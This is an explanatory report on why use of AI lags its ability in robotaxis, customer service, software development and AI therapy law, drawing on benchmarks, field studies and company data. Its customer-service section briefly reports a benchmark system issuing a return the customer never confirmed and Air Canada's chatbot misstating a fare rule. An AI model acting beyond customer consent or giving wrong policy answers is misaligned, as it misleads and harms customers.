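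In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College led by Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's taxis and other hired cars. They retracted the report after Waymo pointed out serious flaws. *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) reported that the revised version found 62% fewer injury crashes for Waymo. That figure is only a rough guide to how Waymo's cars would do in New York, because they had been driven in other cities. Most of the places Waymo has served for more than a few months get little snow, so its system might still need work before it could run all winter in New York.

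In the rest of the country, the law explains much less about where driverless taxis operate. In November 2026, Waymo served 15 metropolitan areas, and Tesla and Zoox ran driverless taxis only on a limited scale. Most of Texas had no service, although state law allowed it. A company needs a reason to put its next cars in such places instead of in San Francisco or Los Angeles.

The number of cars limits how many people can use driverless taxis, a constraint office software doesn't have. Once a company has connected a language model to its files, a second department can often use the same connection at little extra cost, but carrying more taxi passengers takes more vehicles, charging, cleaning and repairs. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026. In September, its California rides averaged at most 24 a day for each car in San Francisco and Los Angeles. At that rate, Waymo would need about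 6,000 cars to reach its goal of a million rides a week. Bloomberg's estimates for early September add up to at least 3,600 cars.

Even so, Waymo wasn't obviously short of cars in California during the summer. Its cars drove 18% more miles there between July and September than in the previous three months, but provided 3% fewer rides. Nearly 48% of the miles had no passenger aboard, up from 41%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars to prepare for new areas. If demand was the problem, a larger fleet would mostly have added empty miles.

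Mapping appears to be a smaller obstacle. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That was roughly a sixth of the area it had served at the start of September. The preparation must have taken longer than a week, but expanding this fast would be difficult if every new neighbourhood required years of work. Most American towns probably lack driverless taxis more because of the cost of the cars and the number of likely passengers than because of the maps or the law.

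## Customer service, where no licence is needed

A shop can use a chatbot to answer its customers without permits or a fleet of cars. Few laws reserve the work for people, so AI is limited mostly by the models or the companies that use them. Much of the work already happens in text, and companies keep transcripts that models can learn from. Anthropic reports that customer service representatives rank second to programmers in observed exposure, and that their main tasks increasingly appear in traffic from businesses that build Claude into their own software.

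### What 90% means over repeated requests

A system that gets 90% of requests right may be less ready to work alone than it looks. If its mistakes occur at random, a customer who contacts the company eight times has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of getting the right answer every time. With a system that is right 99% of the time, the chance is 92%.

Real mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose one request in ten concerns a disputed charge, and a chatbot gets every disputed charge wrong and everything else right. Its success rate is still 90%. But if each customer makes the same kind of request eight times, 90% of customers get eight right answers and the other 10% get eight wrong ones.

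The expected number of mistakes is 100 in every 1,000 requests, whether or not they cluster. If they cluster in disputed charges, the company can send those requests to its staff and leave the rest to the chatbot. If they are random, sorting requests by subject doesn't help, and the company must either check every answer or accept the errors. Clustering also carries a risk, because a chatbot that misreads one rule may misinform everybody who asks about it.

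### Tests with simulated customers

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench* for Sierra, a company that sells AI customer service, to test whether an AI system can succeed repeatedly. A language model plays a customer with private instructions, such as to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed. The AI system talks to this customer, follows the shop's written rules and uses software tools to change orders. It passes if the shop's database ends up exactly as it should and the customer has received the necessary information. The original test had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

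Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. For example, if a system succeeds in three of four attempts, both attempts succeed in three of the six possible pairs, so its pass^2 on that task is 50%.

The best model in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, passed 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail, the chance of passing the same task in all eight attempts, was just under 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so its failures were heavily concentrated in certain tasks. In a sample of retail failures, Yao and colleagues traced more than half to wrong details, such as a wrong total price, and a quarter to wrong decisions about the rules. One customer wanted to exchange two items, but the shop allowed only one exchange per order, and the system used it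 on the first item.

Scores on these tasks have since risen a lot. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecoms tasks at the first attempt. A university leaderboard, Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists a pass rate of 79.5% for one of OpenAI's 2026 models. It also lists a consistency score of 0.83, where 1 means that every task has the same outcome each time. The consistency score would have been around 0.5 if the model had been equally likely to pass every task, so its remaining failures are also concentrated in particular tasks.

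A company can take advantage of this only if it can tell in advance which requests the system will get wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked models to rate their own confidence after each task. In pairs of airline tasks where GPT-5.5 passed one and failed the other, it was more confident about the one it passed 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

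By a rough calculation, that would help little. Suppose a chatbot gets 900 of 1,000 requests right, and its confidence ratings follow bell curves and separate right answers from wrong ones as well as GPT-5.5's did. To catch 80 of the 100 mistakes, the company would also have to pass about 455 correct answers to its staff. The chatbot would handle the remaining 465 or so requests alone and get 20 of them wrong. Sorting requests by subject might work better, but only for subjects where the company already knows the chatbot fails.

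Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. The gains were moderate on the customer service tasks and close to zero on a more open-ended test of general assistants. The most common rule violation in customer service was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a system which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. A chatbot's answer normally goes straight to the customer, without the review a programmer can give suggested code before it takes effect.

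These scores are better for comparing models than for predicting how many real customers would get the right help. Other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, which made some systems look worse than they were. But a system can also pass while breaking a rule, such as by issuing a return the customer never confirmed. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human customers.

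### A bank with 700 documents

In the original test, each business's rules fitted into one document. Real companies often spread their rules over hundreds of manuals and help pages. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an imaginary bank with 698 documents and 97 tasks. An average task draws on about 19 documents and takes nine or ten steps with software tools. The system can discover many of these tools only by reading about them. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the system to cancel it instead.

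GPT-5.2 had the best score at first, 25.5%, and no system passed more than 13.4% of the tasks four times in a row. When Shi and colleagues then gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best score rose only to about 40%, so most failures came from misapplying the rules rather than from not finding them. With one search method, GPT-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 but took roughly nine times as long, which matters when a customer is waiting.

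Newer models have done much better. Sierra reports that GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of the tasks at the first attempt and 20.6% four times in a row. By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, 51.3%, and two other models were within a percentage point of it. Artificial Analysis runs the test independently of Sierra, so differences in set-up may explain some of the increase. Even so, the best published score roughly doubled in nine months, and the best model still fails nearly half the tasks.

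Phone calls are harder for AI than text chats. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, voice systems completed 26–38% of tasks when callers had accents, interrupted or rang from noisy places. Text systems that reason before they answer completed about 85%. If a voice system mishears one letter of a name or email address, it may be unable to confirm who the caller is, and so unable to do anything else. The paper *τ-Voice* attributes 79–90% of failures to the systems' own behaviour. Voice systems are improving quickly, however. ZenML (2026), summarising Sierra's results, reports that the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026.

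### What an AI assistant did for support staff

Companies can also use AI to help their support staff rather than replace them. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses for a large software company. An assistant built on an early GPT model read each chat and suggested replies, which the workers could use, edit or ignore.

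The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, because training places and budget were limited. In total, 1,636 of the workers received it. The researchers compared each worker's results before and after, and used colleagues who didn't yet have the assistant to allow for changes that affected everybody, such as a busy tax season. Comparing workers with themselves mattered because managers chose who received the assistant, and the workers they chose had already been resolving more problems per hour.

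On average, the assistant increased the number of problems resolved per hour by 15%. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30%, and workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. The developers had trained the assistant partly on conversations by top performers, so it probably passed on their methods. Workers remained more productive than before even when the assistant broke down, which suggests that they had learned from it.

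A 15% gain means that each problem takes about 13% less time, far short of the 50% saving that the theoretical ratings require. This shows how little time a company may save when people stay in every conversation, because a worker still has to read the customer's messages, judge the suggestion and wait for the customer to try it. It doesn't show that the ratings are wrong today, since the assistant was much weaker than the models of 2026.

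Faster conversations don't necessarily solve more problems either. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that AI assistance shortened chats and raised customers' ratings. But customers were just as likely to come back within three days, which suggests that the AI hadn't improved the solutions. It also hurt the top performers by disrupting how they worked.

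### Klarna's reversal

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, went much further. In early 2024 it launched a customer service chatbot that it said could do the work of about 700 full-time staff. It expected the chatbot to add about $40 million a year to profit, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. Klarna had frozen most hiring outside engineering the year before.

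In 2025 Klarna began hiring support staff again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service. The chatbot handled routine enquiries well but did poorly on those that required judgement, empathy or problem-solving. Siemiatkowski also wanted customers to know that they could always speak to a person.

Klarna's reversal was small at first. Mezha.Media's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian summary of the Bloomberg report, describes a pilot with two remote workers who log in when Klarna needs them, much as Uber drivers do. Klarna hoped to attract students, people in rural areas and keen users of its app.

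In 2026 Klarna still used AI for routine enquiries and people for complicated ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that the company's total workforce fell from about 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000 in early 2026, and that Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030. About a fifth of the staff leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of them, its workforce would fall below 2,000 in about two years, so his forecast leaves room for a fair amount of hiring.

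Klarna is a poor example of a company giving up on AI. It automated more than its chatbot could do well, then gave some of the work back to people. The model's limits and a management decision both contributed to the reversal, and the same decision might have succeeded with a better model. The claim about 700 staff is Klarna's own, made while it was working closely with OpenAI and before it went public.

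Other employers have rehired, though it is hard to tell how many. Robert Half, a recruitment firm, surveyed 2,000 American hiring managers. Of those surveyed, 32% said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later hired for the same role. Within that group, 40% cited knowledge or context that AI could not replace, and 38% said the work had needed more human oversight or quality control than they expected. The survey covers many kinds of work besides customer service, and a recruitment firm has an interest in the result.

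### Who pays for a wrong answer

A company needs no licence to run a chatbot, but it can still be liable for what the chatbot tells customers. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket, although the airline's rules did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

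The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and an airline can easily afford C$650. But a chatbot could repeat the same mistake to every customer who asks the same question. Liability makes such repeated errors more expensive, which gives companies a reason to keep chatbots away from refunds and other promises about money.

Some laws also require companies to keep people available. EU rules on financial services sold at a distance, which began to apply in June 2026, let consumers dealing with a chatbot ask for a person before they sign a contract. A bank can still automate conversations with customers who don't ask, so the effect on the use of AI depends on how many customers ask. Klarna promised its customers access to a person before these rules applied, for the sake of its brand.

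### How many requests AI resolves

Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, says its chatbot can handle about 47% of customer enquiries. IBTimes UK reports that Ingka retrained many of its support staff as interior design advisers instead of cutting some 8,500 jobs. The 47% is Ingka's own figure, and it may include enquiries from customers who gave up or rang the next day. Klarna's figure of 700 staff measures the volume of work, not how many customers got what they needed.

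The Alibaba experiment shows that an independent estimate of the share of requests AI resolves would have to exclude customers who come back with the same problem. Establishing whether better models have raised that share would take several years of such figures from the same companies. The tests show only that better models could have raised it. They suggest that companies could already automate many simple text requests, provided they know which requests to leave to their staff. On complicated banking requests, models still fail too often to work alone, whatever the law allows.

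## Software development, where model limitations have fallen fastest

The claim that use of AI will catch up with its ability is most likely to hold in programming. Most programmers need no licence, and the law regulates some software, such as code that controls medical devices, but not most business software. A computer can also check programmers' work. A programmer can run automatic tests on new code within minutes, whereas a support manager may discover only weeks later that a chatbot misquoted a refund rule. An AI system can run the same tests, read the error messages and try again without help. AI companies can also use such tests to train their models.

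Anthropic based its coverage figures of 75% for programmers and 33% for computing occupations as a whole on use it recorded in 2025. Models can now complete much longer programming tasks than they could then.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, tracks this improvement with a measure called the time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering and research. METR timed people with relevant experience on many of these tasks and estimated times for the rest. An AI system then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

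The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. A two-hour horizon means that a system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may need much less time. The table gives some of METR's estimates from January 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | Margin of error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
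| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). That is about 200 times the horizon of GPT-4, which was released less than three years earlier. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

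Firms usually need a model to succeed more than half the time, so METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. If a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and its odds of success double each time the task length halves, its odds are one to one on a four-hour task, two to one on a two-hour task and four to one, or 80%, on a one-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than two and a half minutes.

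Real curves may be steeper or flatter than this one. Still, a company can't count on a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours to finish a day and a half of work. That reliability may be enough for a programmer who can test the result and discard a failed attempt, but it is not enough for changes to a payroll system that nobody will check.

The newest estimates are unreliable because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. Of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, it had timed people on only five. METR doesn't consider estimates above 16 hours reliable with its current tasks. The estimates also depend on which tasks are in the set. When METR revised the set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. A correction in March then lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The upward trend is still clear,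 since even the bottom of Opus 4.5's range is about 25 times the top of GPT-4's.

Success on such tasks may not count as success at work. In SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, models try to fix problems in real open-source projects, and automatic tests score the results. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months* reports that maintainers of such projects rejected half of the solutions that had passed, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. So although code is easy to test, the tests cover only part of what has to be checked.

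### The share of code that AI writes

The use of AI to write code has grown quickly as its ability has improved. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it.

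Both companies sell AI and report these shares themselves. Anthropic counts merged code, which is code that has become part of the main version of its software. Google counts new code that AI generated and an engineer accepted, and in 2024 much of that probably came from tools that finish a line as the programmer types. The difference between the two shares therefore reflects dates and definitions as well as how much each company relied on AI.

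Neither share measures how much work AI has taken over. If a programmer still writes 100 lines by hand and has an AI add 400 lines of tests that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share of the code is 80%, but the programmer has saved no time. The State of AI, a trade publication, also points out that Anthropic uses a model it built and that its staff still do a great deal of reviewing, testing and repair.

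People now use coding tools for more than coding. Anthropic examined sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and classed 56% of them as writing, fixing or testing code or as coordinating other agents. Another 17% dealt with running software, 14% with planning or exploring it, and 13% with data analysis or written documents.

### Early gains were small

At first, higher use did not bring much more output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimates that American programmers' use of AI at the end of 2024 raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes to code) they made by 2.4%. This average includes programmers who used no AI, so the gain among users was larger.

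In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they already knew well. METR randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took them 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet they believed it had made them 20% faster, as the blogger Dubach notes. Programmers' own estimates of time saved therefore deserve little trust.

That result is now mainly of historical interest. It applies to a few developers working on mature projects, using models whose horizon was about an hour. METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no change. Many developers also kept tasks out of the trial that they were unwilling to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the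 true gain may have been larger.

The developers' reluctance also shows that people may adopt a tool long before anyone can show how much time it saves. The savings are also hard to measure from records of people's work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a model to estimate how long work by seven METR staff would have taken without Claude Code. The researcher had only 34 known times to check the model against, and concluded that the method probably overstated the savings.

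### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides longer-term evidence from a mid-sized software company, which it followed for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a batch of proposed code changes, which colleagues usually review before somebody merges it. The company let its developers use AI tools without a spending limit.

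He and colleagues had data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company had reached its goal, but other changes may have contributed to the rise.

To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Suppose one developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 33, while those colleagues went from 20 to 22. Dividing the developer's 1.65-fold increase by the colleagues' 1.1-fold increase gives 1.5, so the method would attribute a 1.5-fold increase to AI.

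The main estimate was that output increased 1.46-fold at the level of AI use developers had reached by April 2026. Output rose by only about 12% when developers first used AI, and most of the gain built up over the following months. The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Estimates of the average increase after adoption ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the lowest were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

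The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not simply split their work into smaller pull requests to meet a numerical target. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The number of new features per developer roughly doubled, and bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, although He and colleagues could not tell whether some of those fixes repaired mistakes that AI had made.

The gain depended on the age of the code. Developers who adopted AI produced 44% more pull requests in repositories (stores of a project's code) created since 2022, but 12% more in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may suit the models better. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers on mature projects. It matters for banks and government agencies, whose programmers spend much of their time on old systems.

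By April 2026, about 90% of the company's pull requests were labeled as created by AI. That share rose fastest after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, as one would expect if better models drive use. But the company was also expanding its use of AI tools at the time, and developers were getting more practice with them. When He and colleagues looked for jumps in output after three model releases, they found as large a jump after a made-up release date in August 2025 as after the real ones. Their data therefore can't separate the effect of better models from that of experience.

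### Who reviewed the extra code

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by letting software do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
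| A person's written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People still approved about half of pull requests without comment. Pull requests created by AI took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, even after the researchers adjusted for size. Dubach cites a similar pattern in data on more than 10,000 developers elsewhere, where teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but spent 91% longer on review.

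Quality did not visibly decline. Developers undid merged changes no more often per pull request than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-created pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would probably reveal a sudden collapse in quality, but they could miss rare failures or a gradual build-up of code that nobody on staff understands.

Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. A company that rationed access might have gained less. He and his colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit for the industry because the company was keen on AI, bought it freely and had many new repositories.

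### More code, but few more releases

Code in a merged pull request still has to be released before customers can use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed work beyond the merge, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't and compared how the two groups' output changed.

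The study covered three generations of tools. Autocomplete tools suggest the next few lines, interactive agents work alongside a programmer, and autonomous agents carry out a task on their own and return the result. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete. The total increase reached 140% once developers had interactive agents and 180% once they had autonomous ones. Releases, the finished versions that developers make available to users, rose by only 30%, so the number of commits behind each release more than doubled.

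Quartz (2026) reported that the effect of interactive agents shrank between writing code and releasing software. The agents increased lines of code by 741%, code submitted for review by 65%, and releases by 20%. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* reported that the total effect on commits rose to 240% in a September revision with more than 500,000 developers. The number of projects increased by 80%, but releases increased by only 30%.

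Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, producers would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%. Because substitution is so limited, producers soon need more human work to make use of additional AI-written code.

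The developers weren't assigned to AI tools at random, and those who adopted them may have been starting busier projects. Release counts can also miss improvements. Some teams release on a fixed schedule, so AI could help them put more improvements into each version without releasing more often. Others update a website continuously without formal releases. A 30% rise in releases could therefore understate the increase in useful software.

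Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps across four app marketplaces but no increase in total use, which makes a large hidden gain less likely. Total use is a demanding test, because people have limited time for apps however many programmers make. But the result suggests that the extra software has not yet met much unsatisfied demand.

O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* describes what can delay a product after the code is written. Managers have to choose what to build, designers review it, testers look for faults, and staff check that it complies with rules. Faster coding leaves more half-finished work waiting at each step. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advised companies to find where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help.

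### Agents that wait for people

Anthropic has fewer barriers to using AI than almost any other company, because it makes the model, employs the people who understand it best and has strong reasons to try it. In October 2026 it published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of its workforce. Massenkoff and McCrory, who made the March prediction, wrote it with Nathan Wilmers of MIT and Regina Catipon of the software company Atlassian. They used company records, surveys and interviews with 17 employees.

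At Anthropic, AI agents worked more hours than employees for the first time in March 2026. By August, agents that employees directed were working about six hours for every employee hour, and 19 in research departments, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The researchers assumed that people work 40 hours a week, so agents worked about 240 hours per employee per week. A week has 168 hours, so the average employee must sometimes have had more than one agent running at once.

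Diario TI explains that agent hours are the total running time of agents and any further agents they start, excluding pauses of more than 30 minutes. A slow agent therefore adds more hours than a fast one that does the same job, so an agent hour is not equivalent to an hour of human work. The ratio shows how much people delegate but gives little indication of how much more they get done.

Agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. In an hour-long session, the agent would work for 12 minutes, so doubling its speed would save only six minutes. The employees may still have been busy, because someone who attended to five agents in turn could work all day and leave each agent waiting for four-fifths of the time. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing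 At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

The researchers estimated that engineering and research staff would need 424 hours a week, more than ten times a normal working week, to read everything the agents wrote. Finance and accounting staff would need 43 hours. Employees must therefore trust much of the output, read only part of it or have software check it for them.

Supervising agents has also become a distinct kind of work, in which employees write instructions, coordinate several agents and build systems to track what they do. These tasks grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Meetings took up 20% more of the median employee's time than a year earlier. Anthropic said this was because decisions that one person used to make alone now needed to be confirmed face to face, according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados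 jóvenes* (2026).

Output still rose a lot between December 2025 and May 2026. Commits per engineer grew 5.1-fold, contracts processed per legal employee 3.1-fold, and deals per salesperson 1.7-fold. Hires per recruiter and invoices per accounts payable employee each grew 1.4-fold. The smaller gains in sales and recruitment are unsurprising, since customers and candidates still take time to decide. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that people still handle sales calls and job interviews at Anthropic.

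The researchers also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet adopted them. The adopters' code output rose sharply, and AI-written code was no more likely than human-written code to be deleted or reversed later. But the researchers acknowledge that engineers with ambitious projects may have adopted agents first, and would have written more code anyway. They also caution that more code need not mean better code or more value for the business.

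Junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical hires, and about a third of machine-learning managers said in April 2026 that they were hiring less because of AI. This is consistent with agents doing the simpler coding while people direct them. However, the number of technical hires still grew as Anthropic tripled in size within a year, and such rapid growth makes it hard to tell which changes came from AI.

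The study warns that a laboratory that builds its own models doesn't represent most companies and that others could not copy many of its practices. Anthropic also sells Claude and was preparing to offer its shares to the public, so it benefits from evidence that Claude makes staff productive. The finding about human attention, that agents spend most of a session waiting, is more credible because a company selling agents has little to gain from reporting it.

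### How much of the gap has closed

Companies that wanted to close the gap in writing code closed most of it within about a year. AI's share of merged code rose from almost nothing to more than 80% at Anthropic, and its share of pull requests rose to about 90% at the company He and colleagues studied. This required better models, because a system with GPT-4's horizon could not have completed most of those changes. But developers also needed months of practice, and both companies gave them free access to the tools.

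Much less of the gap closed for software development as a whole. The 30% rise in releases is a sixth of the 180% rise in commits, and an eighth of the later figure of 240%. These fractions only roughly indicate how much of the gap closed, since nobody knows how many releases today's models would allow if every other step could keep up.

Some of the remaining human review is still needed because of model limitations. If maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass automatic tests, somebody has to review the solutions to find that half. A model that wrote acceptable code more reliably would reduce that work. Other reviews may continue mainly from habit. The company that He and colleagues studied left almost a third of pull requests without any human review, and developers did not have to undo a larger share of them. Either many of the earlier reviews had added little, or the harm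 from dropping them had not appeared by April 2026.

In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) looked for a similar limit across occupations. They compared nearly 18,000 work tasks with about 888,000 files of instructions for AI agents that people had published on GitHub. AI tended to be more technically capable in occupations whose tasks resembled these files. But among occupations that require at least a master's degree, the resemblance weakened as pay rose. Lee and colleagues conclude that a task must be feasible before people delegate it, but that feasibility doesn't fully explain which tasks people delegate.

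Published instructions come mostly from technically skilled enthusiasts, and a file on GitHub doesn't prove that anyone uses it. The pattern could also arise because highly paid work is harder to describe in advance. In software, such work includes deciding what a product should do. A programmer can tell an agent to add a payment page, but someone must first decide whether customers want one, and faster coding doesn't speed up that decision.

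## New limits set by legislatures and AI developers

Few laws restricted programmers' use of AI tools, and developers sold each new model soon after finishing it. Neither condition holds everywhere. In 2025 and 2026, several American states passed laws that reserve tasks for people or require a person to check an AI's decision. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withheld some of its models' abilities from most customers. The use of AI can catch up with what AI could do only if existing barriers fall faster than legislatures and developers add new ones.

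### Therapy in Illinois

Since 1 August 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* has barred people and companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

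Licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and note-taking if they take full responsibility for it. The client must agree in writing before a therapist uses AI on a recorded or transcribed session, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. AI may also draft a treatment plan for the therapist to review and approve, but it may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate with clients as a therapist would, or detect their emotions or mental states. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing.

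Suppose a therapist treats a man for panic attacks. AI could write up a session and propose a six-week treatment plan for her approval. She could not let the same software talk him through an attack at midnight, even if she read every exchange the next morning.

Other states have drawn the line in different places. The table follows National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*.

| State | Chatbots for the public | AI in a therapist's own work |
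|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Therapy must come from a licensed professional | May draft plans for approval, may not detect emotions |
| Nevada | No AI therapy chatbots | Generally administrative tasks only |
| Maine | Therapy must come from a qualified professional | May draft plans for approval |
| Rhode Island | Therapy must come from a qualified professional | May not determine treatment plans, with limited exceptions |
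| Colorado | Companies may not present AI as a therapist | May draft plans for approval |

Vermont also requires a qualified professional, and Tennessee forbids companies to present AI as a therapist. Utah expressly allows mental health chatbots that disclose they are AI. Colorado's law took effect on 12 August 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *Law to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Goes into Effect*. From January 2027, a second Colorado law will bar health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy. AI eye exams spread slowly before they had a billing code, which suggests that a payment ban could restrict use a good deal even where the service stays legal.

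California nearly joined the stricter states, but on 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 903, which would have prohibited companies from offering psychotherapy through chatbots. The bill would have let clinicians use AI for therapeutic decisions if they approved the results, but Newsom objected that this requirement covered even routine screening decisions. He invited a narrower version, and the bill's author plans to try again in the session that opens on 7 December. Newsom did sign a law that, from January 2027, stops health facilities from using AI to perform a licensed professional's functions independently, with limited exceptions.

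### What people use anyway

These laws mainly restrict those who offer therapy. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* pointed out that the Illinois act doesn't penalise people who ask a general chatbot about their mental health. The man with panic attacks can therefore open ChatGPT and get much the same conversation that his therapist isn't allowed to arrange for him. It is less clear whether the company behind the chatbot breaks the law. The company hasn't advertised therapy, but the act also forbids providing it, and the act's definition of therapy could cover a long conversation meant to make somebody feel better.

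It is uncertain how many people use chatbots in place of a therapist. About half of American adults used chatbots as of February 2026, and a quarter used them daily, according to a survey cited in National Law Review. Among teenagers, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month, according to a Common Sense Media survey cited in El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*. None of these figures measures use in place of a therapist. To find out whether the Illinois ban changed that use, researchers would have to compare Illinois with similar states before and after August 2025.

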